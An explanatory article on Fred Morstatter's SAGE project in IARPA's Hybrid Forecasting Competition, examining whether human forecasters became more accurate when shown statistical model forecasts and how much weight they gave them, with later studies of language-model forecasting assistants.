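# Fred Morstatter's findings on how human forecasters use machine model outputs

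## The forecasting competition and what forecasters were shown

Fred Morstatter is a computer scientist at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California (USC). His findings on human forecasters come from one project, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a website where members of the public assigned probabilities to future world events, such as the price of oil, the number of protests in a country, or the result of an election. For some questions, a statistical model also produced a forecast, which some participants could see before answering. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing the model's forecast made those participants more accurate, and how closely they followed it.

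SAGE was one entry in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. SAGE went through two long trials, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

Morstatter told USC Viterbi's *ISI Spotlight* (2019) that he joined ISI in July 2017. IARPA announced the competition a month later. His staff page, USC Information Sciences Institute's *Fred Morstatter*, lists him as "key personnel" on the programme, but Aram Galstyan, director of ISI's artificial intelligence division, led the project. Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) names many other contributors, including Pedro Szekely, who managed the data, Gleb Satyukov, who built the pages that users saw, and researchers from four other universities. Morstatter is the first of 23 authors on the paper that describes the system, Morstatter,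 Galstyan and colleagues' *SAGE* (2019). He is second of 29 on the main results paper, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues' *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), and third of four on a study of how much weight people gave the model, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues' *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020).

### Why IARPA paired people with models

IARPA had already run a forecasting tournament with people only, called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), from 2011 to 2015. Research teams collected probability judgments from crowds and looked for the best way to pool them. A University of Pennsylvania team under the social scientist Philip Tetlock won with some 2,000 volunteers, from whom Tetlock picked out a small set of exceptionally accurate "superforecasters", according to Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019). Tetlock's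 team beat the benchmark methods by more than 50%, which Seth Goldstein, who managed the HFC for IARPA, called the largest improvement on record for forecasts made by human judgment.

IARPA had also paid for forecasting systems with no people in them, including one that predicted civil unrest in cities from more than 30,000 data feeds. Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers' Day*, told prospective bidders that research was missing on how people and machines should work together. People can reason about questions that have no data behind them, and models can process hundreds of data series with little effort. Together they might forecast better than either alone, and the same crowd might be able to answer more questions. Goldstein planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to save human effort for the questions that needed it.

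The competition began in August 2017 with three teams, led by USC, Raytheon BBN Technologies and HRL Laboratories. Raytheon (2018) put BBN's contract at $14.5 million. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists the independent testers as the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government, and two forecasting companies, Good Judgment and Cultivate Labs. The testers recruited forecasters and ran a human-only system, similar to ACE, as the benchmark for the hybrids. By early 2020 USC and BBN were the finalists. IARPA had planned a four-year programme, but the work ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, according to the agency's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page.

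### One question from publication to score

On 4 September 2019, a question opened on SAGE about the price of gasoline in the Nairobi market in November 2019. The rule below the question said that the answer would come from price data published online by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which monitors food insecurity, and specified which entries to look up. Forecasting closed on 29 November. Starting the next Wednesday, someone would check the source weekly until the figure appeared.

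Every HFC question had two to five answer options, which did not overlap and covered every possible outcome. For a price, the options were ranges that the question writers set from the past values of the series. A question on Japan's Nikkei share index, for example, had one option for values below 20,550, one for 20,550 to 21,750, and one for values above 21,750. Forecasters divided 100% among the options using sliders that would not accept any other total. They could also add a written justification and read other people's. They could change their numbers as often as they liked while the question was open, and if they never came back, their last forecast stood.

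Once the answer is known, the forecast gets a Brier score. For each option, take the probability, subtract 1 if the option came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then add up the squares. Suppose the gasoline question had three price ranges and a forecaster gave them 60%, 30% and 10%. If the first range is correct, the score is

(0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26.

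Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for putting 100% on a wrong answer. A person with no idea, who gives each of the three options a third, scores 0.67. The 60/30/10 forecaster would have done much worse, scoring 1.26, if the third range had come true. With C options, equal probabilities score (C − 1)/C, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question and 0.8 for a question with five options.

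Squaring the errors also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ but reports f₁, f₂ and f₃, their expected score is the sum of (fᵢ − pᵢ)² plus an amount that does not depend on the report. That sum is smallest, at zero, when the report matches the belief.

The plain formula ignores the order of price ranges, so 30% on the range next to the truth adds as much to the score as 30% on the range furthest away. For ordered questions, the HFC used a variant described in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018) by Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, who built SAGE's module for forecasting data series. It split the ordered options in two at every possible place, scored each split as a two-option question, and averaged the scores.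 Three ranges allow two splits. The 60/30/10 forecast becomes 60/40 at the first split, which scores 0.32, and 90/10 at the second, which scores 0.02, for an average of 0.17. If the forecaster had said 60/10/30, the plain score would still be 0.26, but the ordered score would rise to 0.25. In the second trial, 154 of the 398 questions were ordered.

Because people revise their forecasts, the score for a question is an average over the days it was open. Under the plain formula, someone who held 60/30/10 for the first half of the period and 90/10/0 for the second would get the average of 0.26 and 0.02, which is 0.14. Benjamin and colleagues filled in the days before a person's first forecast with the median score of that person's group, so that no one could skip the hard early days by starting late. They also rescaled the scores on each question to a common mean and spread before comparing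 groups, because some questions are much harder than others.

### Where the model forecast came from

On questions with suitable data, some forecasters saw only a chart of past values. Others saw the same chart with the model's prediction, drawn as a green line extending into the future, and its 95% interval, drawn as a shaded green band around the line. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value should fall inside the band 95 times in 100. Forecasters were free to ignore any of this information.

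The standard model was ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predicts the next value in a series from the series' recent values and the errors of the model's recent predictions. If a series drifts up or down over time, ARIMA works with the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. It uses no other information, so news of a coming fuel tax in Kenya would not affect the forecast until prices moved.

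ARIMA produces a number with a margin of error, but SAGE needed a probability for each answer option. Abeliuk and colleagues describe the conversion, which assumes that the model's errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In an invented example for Nairobi, the model predicts a price of 110 shillings a litre, with a 95% band from 100 to 120. On a bell curve, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation here is about 5 shillings. If the options are under 105, 105 to 115, and over 115, the model forecast is the area under the curve for each option, about 16%, 68% and 16%. If the band were twice as wide, the probabilities would be about 31%, 38% and 31%. The system updated the forecast as new data came in.

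Under the HFC's rules, a team could fix bugs in its system but could not choose the data, model or settings for a particular question by hand. IARPA wanted systems that could handle hundreds of questions, and teams sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the questions that depended on it went live. Software therefore had to match the wording of each question to a data series, download the series and keep it current, work out how far ahead to forecast, and pick the ARIMA settings, for which Beger and Ward used an existing automatic routine. Forecasters were still free to build their own models.

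The model could make forecasts only for questions with a series of numbers behind them. It covered 177 of the 398 questions (44%) in the second trial, and 49 of 156 in the part of the first trial that Beger and Ward analysed. So even people in the groups with access to the model answered most of their questions without seeing a model forecast. Some questions, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer a military attack before February 2019, had no obvious series to extend. For these, Morstatter and colleagues built a heatmap showing how often similar events had happened.

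### Who saw what

The experiments compared groups of forecasters who saw different amounts of this material. The papers label the groups A to D.

| Group | What forecasters saw | First trial (2018) | Second trial (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-aid (A) | The question and the answer sliders | Volunteers by random assignment; Mechanical Turk workers from May | 538 paid Turk workers from the same pool, on the evaluators' own platform |
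| Chart-only (B) | Also a chart of past data | Volunteers only, by random assignment | 190 paid Turk workers, by random assignment |
| Chart-and-model (C) | Also the model forecast, drawn on the chart | Volunteers by random assignment; Turk workers from May | 158 paid Turk workers, by random assignment |
| Interactive (D) | Also controls for changing the model and its settings | No such group | 199 paid Turk workers, by random assignment |

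Forecasting in the first trial started on 7 March 2018. So many people had signed up that IARPA added a second intake in mid-April, according to Good Judgment Open's *HFC Challenge*. The volunteers were less active than the organisers had expected, and on 2 May workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, began to join them. The organisers assigned these workers to the no-aid group or the chart-and-model group and added none to the chart-only group.

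That decision damaged the experiment because the chart-only group now consisted entirely of volunteers, while the groups on either side of it were mixed. A raw difference between groups could therefore reflect who was in them. Abeliuk and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only unpaid volunteers. Bugs in the data and forecasting software, mostly early in the trial, also meant that some charts were out of date or wrong. This is harder to correct for because, according to Beger and Ward, it is difficult to reconstruct what a given person saw on a given day.

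In the second trial, from April to November 2019, all the forecasters were Turk workers. Those on SAGE earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, including three updates to earlier ones where possible. Accurate forecasters could also win prizes of $50 to $200. The chart-only group had a research tool with news articles as well as the charts.

Members of the new interactive group could switch from ARIMA to another model, change the stretch of past data the model learned from, or set the centre and spread of the forecast themselves. Benjamin and colleagues added the group because of earlier research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to forgive a formula's mistakes less readily than a person's. One known way to reduce this aversion is to give people some control over the formula. A random draw, separate from the group assignments, decided which SAGE forecasters took about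 half an hour of cartoon-style training on probability, how the models worked, and the dangers of trusting them too much or too little.

In 2018, the no-aid group used a basic version of the team's own platform. In 2019, the evaluators ran that group on another website, so any difference between it and the SAGE groups could come from the website as easily as from the missing chart. Comparing the chart-only group with the chart-and-model group is a cleaner test, because in 2019 both used the same site under the same terms and differed only in whether they could see the model forecast. Even on that comparison, the two trials gave different results on whether seeing the model helped.

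## Whether seeing a model forecast made people more accurate

### The first trial

In the first trial, volunteers who could see the model forecast did worse than those who could not. Beger and Ward analysed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions from May to August 2018. Volunteers given no aid had an average Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for those given only a chart and 0.37 for those given both a chart and the model forecast. Turk workers, who made four-fifths of the forecasts, scored almost the same without any aid (0.44) as with the chart and the model forecast (0.43).

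The volunteers' scores suggest that charts make people more accurate and model forecasts make them less accurate. Beger and Ward found the same pattern in a regression that held constant whether the forecaster was a volunteer and whether the question had data. Seeing a chart was still associated with slightly better scores, and seeing a model forecast with slightly worse ones. But all the factors in the regression together explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

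There is a good reason to doubt that the aids caused even these small differences. SAGE had no data series for 101 of the questions, so on those nobody saw a chart or a model forecast, whatever their group. If the aids explained the gaps between groups, the gaps should have disappeared there. They did not, as the volunteers' average scores show:

| Volunteers | Questions with no data | Questions with a chart and a model forecast |
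|---|---|---|
| No-aid group | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Chart-only group | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Chart-and-model group | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The chart-only volunteers beat the no-aid volunteers by 0.05 both on questions with a chart and on questions without one. The chart-and-model volunteers trailed the chart-only volunteers by 0.12 on questions where they saw no model forecast and by 0.09 where they saw one. By this comparison, the chart had no effect and the model forecast may have helped by 0.03. The regression could not show this because it had no term for each person's group.

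Beger and Ward wondered whether charts had a lasting effect, perhaps by reminding people to think about past rates even when they had no chart. The evidence counts against that. The least active chart-only volunteers did as well on questions without charts as the busiest ones, who had seen far more charts. The chart-and-model volunteers also saw the same charts, but they got no better at questions without them. A simpler explanation is that the chart-only group may have ended up with better forecasters by chance. That group had no Turk workers, so there is no second set of people to check this against. Beger and Ward concluded that the reason for the group's success was unclear.

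Faulty data also made the results harder to interpret. One question asked how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018. The official figures came in monthly PDF reports that software could not easily read, so SAGE used a substitute source, whose values fell in the wrong answer range. The chart-and-model volunteers did poorly, as one might expect, scoring 0.45. Yet the chart-only volunteers, who saw the same wrong chart, scored 0.07, slightly better than the 0.11 of volunteers who had no aid. The chart-only and no-aid scores are weak evidence because they rest on five forecasts each, but they are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people followed what was on the screen.

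If bad model forecasts made people less accurate, good ones should have helped. Beger and Ward picked out ten questions on which the model had beaten every group of people, scoring 55% better than the average across groups. On these questions, the chart-and-model volunteers did 24% worse than that average, while the no-aid volunteers did 13% better and the chart-only volunteers 4% better. Turk workers did about equally badly with the model forecast (25% worse than average) and without it (23% worse). The volunteer samples were small, with only eight people in the no-aid group, but these results don't suggest that people shown an excellent forecast moved far enough towards it to benefit.

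Following the model would have made most volunteers less accurate anyway. On the questions it covered, the model scored 0.39, worse than the 0.28 of volunteers with no aid. Turk workers with no aid also scored 0.39, so copying the model would not have changed their accuracy on average. The model did beat the volunteers on two questions about killings by the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, scoring 0.36 against their 0.65. It also did well on counts of hacking incidents and on some counts of protests and violence. To get these series, a person would have had to download a database of individual events and add them up. On food prices, which anyone can look up, the volunteers scored 0.12 and the model 0.39.

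### Individual forecasters in the second trial

People had more reason to listen to the model in 2019, because ARIMA did better than the average human forecast on the 153 questions where Benjamin and colleagues could compare them. But access to the model did little to improve the average forecaster's accuracy. The scores below are in standard deviations, where 0 is the average for a question and negative numbers are better than average.

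| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-aid | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Chart-only | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
| Chart-and-model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Interactive | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The no-aid group had the best mean and median, but it worked on a different website. In the cleaner comparison, the chart-and-model group did very slightly better than the chart-only group, by 0.012 standard deviations on the mean and 0.042 on the median.

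Benjamin and colleagues put more weight on the 25th percentile, the cut-off for the best quarter of a group's scores. The chart-and-model group did best on this measure. Its lead over the no-aid group was clearest on questions with charts, where it scored −0.618 and the no-aid group scored −0.545. They concluded from this that model forecasts help "skilled" forecasters but not average ones.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because "skilled" here means having a good score in the trial, so someone who got lucky counts as skilled. A proper test would first sort people by skill, for example by their record on earlier questions, and then check whether the better ones gained more from the model. The best quarter is also probably a quarter of the scores rather than of the people, so the same person could be in it on one question and outside it on the next. The spreads in the table are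 all close to 1, which is about what single-question scores would give after the rescaling. Averages of each person's scores over dozens of questions would normally be closer together.

The chart-and-model group also had the widest spread of scores, which can improve the best quarter without any gain in average accuracy. On a bell curve, the 25th percentile lies 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. Raising the standard deviation from 0.987 to 1.143 would therefore lower the 25th percentile by 0.67 × 0.156, or about 0.10, with the mean unchanged. The actual gap between the chart-and-model and chart-only groups at the 25th percentile was 0.065. This check is rough because Brier scores do not follow a bell curve (most are decent and a few are terrible), but it shows that the wider spread could explain the better 25th percentile without any difference in skill.

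The model could have caused the wide spread. The chart-and-model group had a better 25th percentile and median than the chart-only group but almost the same mean, so some of its worse scores must have been worse than the chart-only group's. That would happen if people followed a model that was usually decent and occasionally far off. Benjamin and colleagues found a small number of very bad model forecasts, some due to faulty data. But with 158 people in one group and 190 in the other, a few individuals could also account for the difference in spread.

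Members of the interactive group very rarely adjusted the model. They had the best mean score of the three SAGE groups, but this is weak evidence that the tools helped, because they did not do well on questions with charts, where the tools could have made a difference. Since so few people used the controls, the trial provides little evidence about whether control over a model makes people more willing to use it.

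The half-hour training gave a clearer result. Trained forecasters did 0.56 standard deviations better than people who had read popular articles about forecasting instead. Benjamin and colleagues checked that the trained group had not been better to begin with. The course also covered topics other than models, so the gain may have had little to do with them.

### Pooled forecasts in the second trial

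Model access looked more useful once the researchers pooled people's forecasts. On questions that their strongest model covered, the combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts had a 6% better Brier score than that of people who could not. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

A group's pooled forecast can improve even when its average member hardly does, because its accuracy depends on how much the members' forecasts differ as well as on how accurate each one is. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.02, an average of 0.26, but their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.18. If both had said 64%, their average score would also be 0.26, but pooling would not improve it because they agree. SAGE's formula also gave more weight to people with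 good track records, so their improvements would have affected the pooled forecast more.

The same arithmetic means a shared model could do harm by drawing everyone towards one number. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less so. The 6% result shows no sign of this harm in SAGE, but is too uncertain to rule it out.

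Morstatter described the results more confidently in February 2020, three months after the trial ended. "Thanks to the machine models we have in our system," he told Mesch, forecasters "are doing better than the control system", which had only people. He was right if he meant SAGE's pooled forecasts, which beat the human-only benchmark. But the statement does not fit the results he and his colleagues later published for individual forecasters, in which the no-aid group had the better mean and median. He also gave the models more credit than the evidence supported, since the only direct estimate of how much model access helped pooled forecasts, 6%, was not statistically significant.

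### Assistants that forecasters can talk to

SAGE's model gave everyone the same line on a chart, and forecasters could not ask why the line rose or whether it accounted for an election. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecasters can hold a conversation, asking for a number, the reasoning behind it, background facts, or criticism of a forecast they have already made. A language model can attempt almost any question, including ones with no data series. It can also give different people different answers, or persuade someone to accept a bad one.

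In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested such assistants on 991 people recruited online. On 21 November 2023 the participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. Everyone had to send an assistant at least one message and could then use it as much as they liked.

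The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants, none of which could search the internet. One ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, and was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model but was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The comparison group got an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

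People with the superforecasting assistant had errors 24% smaller than the comparison group's, and people with the deliberately bad assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, which is puzzling because the assistants differed greatly. When the researchers asked each assistant directly to forecast the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December, the superforecasting assistant's forecast was 20% too high and the bad one's was 471% too high.

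One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, partly explains why the bad assistant improved accuracy. Many people gave figures that were far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's users happened to give much higher figures, which were closer to the truth. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded that question, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one still improved it by 29%. They suspect that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder, whatever the model's own forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that their experiment does not isolate that mechanism.

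These gains look much larger than anything in SAGE, but they are hard to compare because everyone in this study had a chatbot. The 24% and 28% therefore measure the advantage of a strong assistant that discusses forecasts over a weak one that refuses to. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that people with no chatbot might have done better still, though they think this unlikely. Participants also answered six questions in one sitting, while SAGE's forecasters worked for months and updated their answers.

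Schoenegger and colleagues had a better design than SAGE's for testing whether skill mattered. They sorted people using a separate set of short forecasting questions, then checked whether the better half gained more from the assistants, and found no difference. The sorting was crude because it relied on only three events, but it did not use the scores that the assistants might have improved.

The results for pooled forecasts were inconsistent. Across all six questions, the group with the bad assistant had the most accurate median forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, that group's median was the least accurate, and the superforecasting group's was the most accurate.

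By 2026, language models had become much better at forecasting on their own. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points. With models this good, the harder test for a forecaster who uses one is beating the model alone.

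*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared forecasting with and without AI in a small pilot in Berkeley, California. Teams of three forecast events from Polymarket, a betting market, due between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Each person entered their own forecast. Lower scores are better on Ming's scale, and answering 50% every time scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and the four models alone averaged 5.5.

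Scores varied widely among the people with a model, and Ming grouped them afterwards by how they had used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, better than people without AI but worse than the models alone. Nine people who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine, who questioned the model in a back-and-forth exchange and explored what it might have missed, scored 3.8. Ming found that these nine rated higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives.

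Averaged over all three styles, people with a model scored about 13.6, slightly better than the 14.7 of people without one. The second SAGE trial also had a small average gain and a wide spread. The differences between styles may reflect who chose each style more than the style itself, and teammates' scores were not independent. Ming also excluded one participant whose score was below zero, which is impossible for an average of squared errors and suggests a mistake in the data.

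In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Their benefit from AI therefore seems to have come from the model's answers rather than the conversation. Schoenegger and colleagues suspected the opposite about their own participants.

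## How much weight forecasters gave the model, and when

Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that the unpaid volunteers in SAGE's first trial kept, on average, 86% of their own view and moved only 14% of the way to the model's forecast. Giving the forecast so little weight is one reason that seeing it might do little for accuracy. Another is that the forecast might be no better than what people already believe. Abeliuk told USC Viterbi in 2021, "We expected many instances where forecasters over-relied on the models."

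### Estimating the weight

The estimate assumes that a person starts with a prior belief, sees the model forecast, and reports a mix of the two:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

Here x is the prior belief, m is the model forecast, y is the forecast the person enters, and α is the weight on their own view. α is 1 for someone who ignores the model and 0 for someone who copies it. Suppose a person would have given an event a 40% chance and the model gives it 70%. With an α of 0.86, they enter 0.86 × 40% + 0.14 × 70% = 44.2%.

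Laboratory studies of advice usually ask people for an estimate before and after showing them the advice, so the researchers know each person's initial estimate. SAGE put the model forecast on the question page from the start and never recorded what people believed beforehand. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore used the chart-only group's forecasts as a stand-in for those beliefs. The organisers had assigned volunteers at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs, on average, before one of them saw the model.

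If the chart-only group averages 40%, the chart-and-model group averages 44.2% and the model forecast is 70%, the people who saw the model have moved 4.2 points out of a possible 30, or 14%. The spread of the forecasts also indicates how much weight people gave the model. At that weight, two people with prior beliefs of 30% and 50% would report 35.6% and 52.8%, narrowing the gap between them from 20 points to 17.2. Mixing in the model multiplies every gap by α, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by α². The researchers assumed that beliefs follow a bell curve and searched for the α that made the forecasts they observed most likely.

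They repeated this for each question and time window, since both the news and the model forecast changed from day to day. A window lasted a week or a quarter of the question's duration, whichever was longer. They dropped windows with fewer than four forecasts in either group. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the probability people gave to the option that turned out to be correct, so a shift from one wrong option to another did not count as movement.

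The variances give a rough check on the result. The average variance appears to have been 0.073 among people who did not see the model and 0.052 among those who did. The paper labels the two figures the other way round, but this is probably a mistake, because the same sentence describes a decrease and the formula does not allow an increase. The square root of 0.052/0.073 is 0.84, close to the mean α of 0.86. The check is only partly independent, because the fitting procedure had already used the spread.

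A bigger worry is that the chart-only volunteers may have been a poor stand-in for the chart-and-model volunteers. In the first trial, the chart-and-model volunteers were less accurate even on questions with no model forecast. If the two groups already differed as forecasters, some of the model's apparent influence, or lack of it, reflects that difference. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated separate prior beliefs for more and less skilled forecasters, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

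An average α also doesn't show how individuals behaved. If 14 people in 100 copied the model and the other 86 ignored it, the group's average would move as far as if everyone had shifted 14% of the way toward it. An α near 1 could reflect confidence in oneself or distrust of the model, and Abeliuk and colleagues note that they could not separate the two. Some people may also not have looked at the green line.

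### When people gave the model more weight

The researchers ran a regression on 526 estimates of α to see what made it rise or fall. They split the volunteers into a better and a worse half based on their skill on 126 separate questions. SAGE had no chart or model forecast for these questions, most of which had no numerical answer.

The better half had a baseline α of about 0.85 and the worse half about 0.93. In the earlier example, with a prior belief of 40% and a model forecast of 70%, a skilled forecaster would report 44.6% and a less skilled one 42.0%. The other factors shifted α from these baselines as follows, where a minus sign means more weight on the model:

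| Factor | Change in α |
|---|---|
| Model forecast confirms people's beliefs | −0.058 |
| Model forecast is further from people's beliefs | −0.060 |
| Model is more helpful (beats more of the chart-only group) | −0.031 |
| Model has a better record on earlier questions | −0.021 |
| Question is harder | +0.021 |
| Chart-only forecasts vary more (uncertainty) | −0.011 |

The "confirms" row compares yes with no, and the other rows give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. These effects are small, since even a shift of 0.060 in α moves the final forecast by less than 2 points when the model and the prior belief are 30 points apart. All the factors together, including skill, explained about 17% of the variation in α.

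Forecasters could not know whether the model would help on an open question, so giving it more weight when it did help suggests some judgment. When the researchers estimated this effect separately by skill, it was −0.046 for the better half and −0.015 for the worse half, and only the better half's figure was clearly different from zero. The gap between the two estimates is 0.031, with a standard error of roughly 0.018 if the two are independent, so chance could account for it. Abeliuk therefore went a little too far when he told USC Viterbi that better forecasters could tell when to trust the model and average ones could not.

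Abeliuk and colleagues found that people gave the model more weight when it confirmed their beliefs, a tendency known as confirmation bias. But they used an unusual definition of "confirming". They took the certain answer (0% or 100% on a yes/no question) nearest to people's average forecast, and counted the model as confirming if its forecast was at least as close to that answer. If people's average was 70%, a model forecast of 95% would be confirming and one of 65% would not, even though 65% is much closer to 70%. The measure therefore mixes agreement with confidence, and people may have been responding to how confident the model's forecast looked.

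The measure may also be partly circular. According to the paper's list of variables, the average forecast it uses came from the chart-and-model group, whose members had already seen the model. If people start at 40% and the model forecasts 90%, giving the model 14% of the weight moves them to 47%, which is still on the "no" side, so the model counts as disconfirming. Giving it 30% moves them to 55%, and the same forecast counts as confirming. Heavy use of the model can therefore cause it to be counted as confirming, and confirmation can also lead to heavier use.

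Abeliuk told USC Viterbi that forecasters "readily dismissed the model prediction when it disagreed with their pre-existing beliefs". But people gave a model forecast more weight, as a proportion, the further it was from their beliefs, which suggests the opposite. This held for both confirming and disconfirming forecasts, though the effect was stronger for confirming ones. The result could be an artefact, because when the model forecast is close to the prior belief, the average forecast hardly changes whatever weight people use. The estimate of that weight, α, then depends mostly on the spread of forecasts and is less reliable.

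The paper contradicts itself about how people used the model on difficult questions. The results section says they trusted it less, which matches the positive coefficient in the table, but the discussion section says they took its advice. The coefficient supports the results section only weakly, because it is less than twice its standard error.

The evidence on anchoring is weaker still. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen, even an arbitrary one. SAGE's designers wanted some anchoring because they hoped the model forecast would give people an impartial starting point. Earlier research had found that anchors have less influence on people who are uncertain, so the researchers expected α to rise with uncertainty. Instead it fell slightly, and the change was indistinguishable from zero in the main regression. People moved only 14% of the way to the model's forecast,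 so there was little anchoring to explain.

### What ignoring the model cost

Abeliuk and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether these habits hurt accuracy. They took the chart-only group's forecasts as the starting beliefs, used the regression to predict α for each question and window, and mixed in the model forecast accordingly. Then they changed one coefficient at a time, for example making the simulated forecasters more easily swayed by a confirming forecast, and measured the change in the Brier score. They analyzed questions on which the model beat more than half of the chart-only group separately from the rest.

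Confirmation affected the weights greatly but accuracy only marginally. When a good model forecast confirms people's beliefs, those beliefs are already about right, so people gain little by revising them. The harm came from poor forecasts that confirmed mistaken beliefs. Giving more weight to a model with a good record helped on questions where the model was good and hurt about as much where it was poor. Lowering α uniformly also helped in some cases and hurt in others, but the losses were larger than the gains. The researchers concluded that people were right to rely heavily on their own views unless they had strong grounds to expect the model to do better. A better sense of when the model was helpful would have improved accuracy.

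Brier scores penalize large errors heavily, which helps explain the lopsided result. Suppose someone gives 70% to an event that then happens, scoring 0.18. Giving half the weight to a model forecast of 90% would improve the score to 0.08, but giving half the weight to a forecast of 20% would worsen it to 0.61. With an α of 0.86, the scores would be 0.15 and 0.27, so the person gains less from the good forecast but loses much less from the bad one.

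That argument works because the model in the example is worse than the person on average. If the two were equally accurate, and did not always make the same errors, the best mix would be half and half. In general, let A be the person's average squared error, B the model's, and C the average product of their errors. The expected squared error of the mix is

α²A + (1 − α)²B + 2α(1 − α)C,

which is smallest when α = (B − C)/(A + B − 2C). On first-trial questions with model forecasts, the chart-only volunteers scored 0.23 and the model 0.39. If their errors were unrelated, C would be zero and the best α would be 0.39/0.62, or 0.63. An α of 0.86 would be best if the errors had a correlation of about two-thirds. That is quite possible, because a surprising event catches out people and models alike, but the study did not estimate the correlation. The volunteers had good reason to favour their own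 views, and may still have overdone it.

Morstatter told USC Viterbi that some of his teammates began the competition thinking it was "a foregone conclusion" that the models would beat people. The 2020 study covers only the first trial. In the second, ARIMA beat the average human forecast, so an α of 0.86 would have been harder to justify.

### Whether people discount machines in particular

The best-known explanation for ignoring a model is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. In one, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Those who had watched the model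 were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments, so avoiding it cost people money.

SAGE's volunteers also gave the model less weight when its record was poor. The model was often less accurate than people, so this may have been sensible learning rather than unfair bias against machines.

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and let them guess again. Half the participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and they moved 45% of the way toward it. The other half read that it came from other people and moved 30% of the way. In another experiment, 88% chose to bet on an algorithm's estimate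 over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues note that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent.

Their measure, weight on advice, equals 1 − α. In earlier research, people typically moved 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice. SAGE's volunteers gave the model a weight of 14%, less than half as much. Differences between the settings could explain the gap. Logg's participants had to look at nearly perfect advice and then answer again, whereas SAGE's volunteers could skip the chart and had days or weeks to find their own information.

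In Logg's work, forecasting experience did not make people more open to algorithms. When 70 US national security professionals and 301 Mechanical Turk workers forecast events such as Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union, the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the Turk workers when the advice came from an algorithm. In SAGE, the more accurate forecasters gave the model more weight than the less accurate ones did. The groups are not equivalent, because Logg and colleagues defined expertise by occupation and Abeliuk and colleagues defined skill by accuracy.

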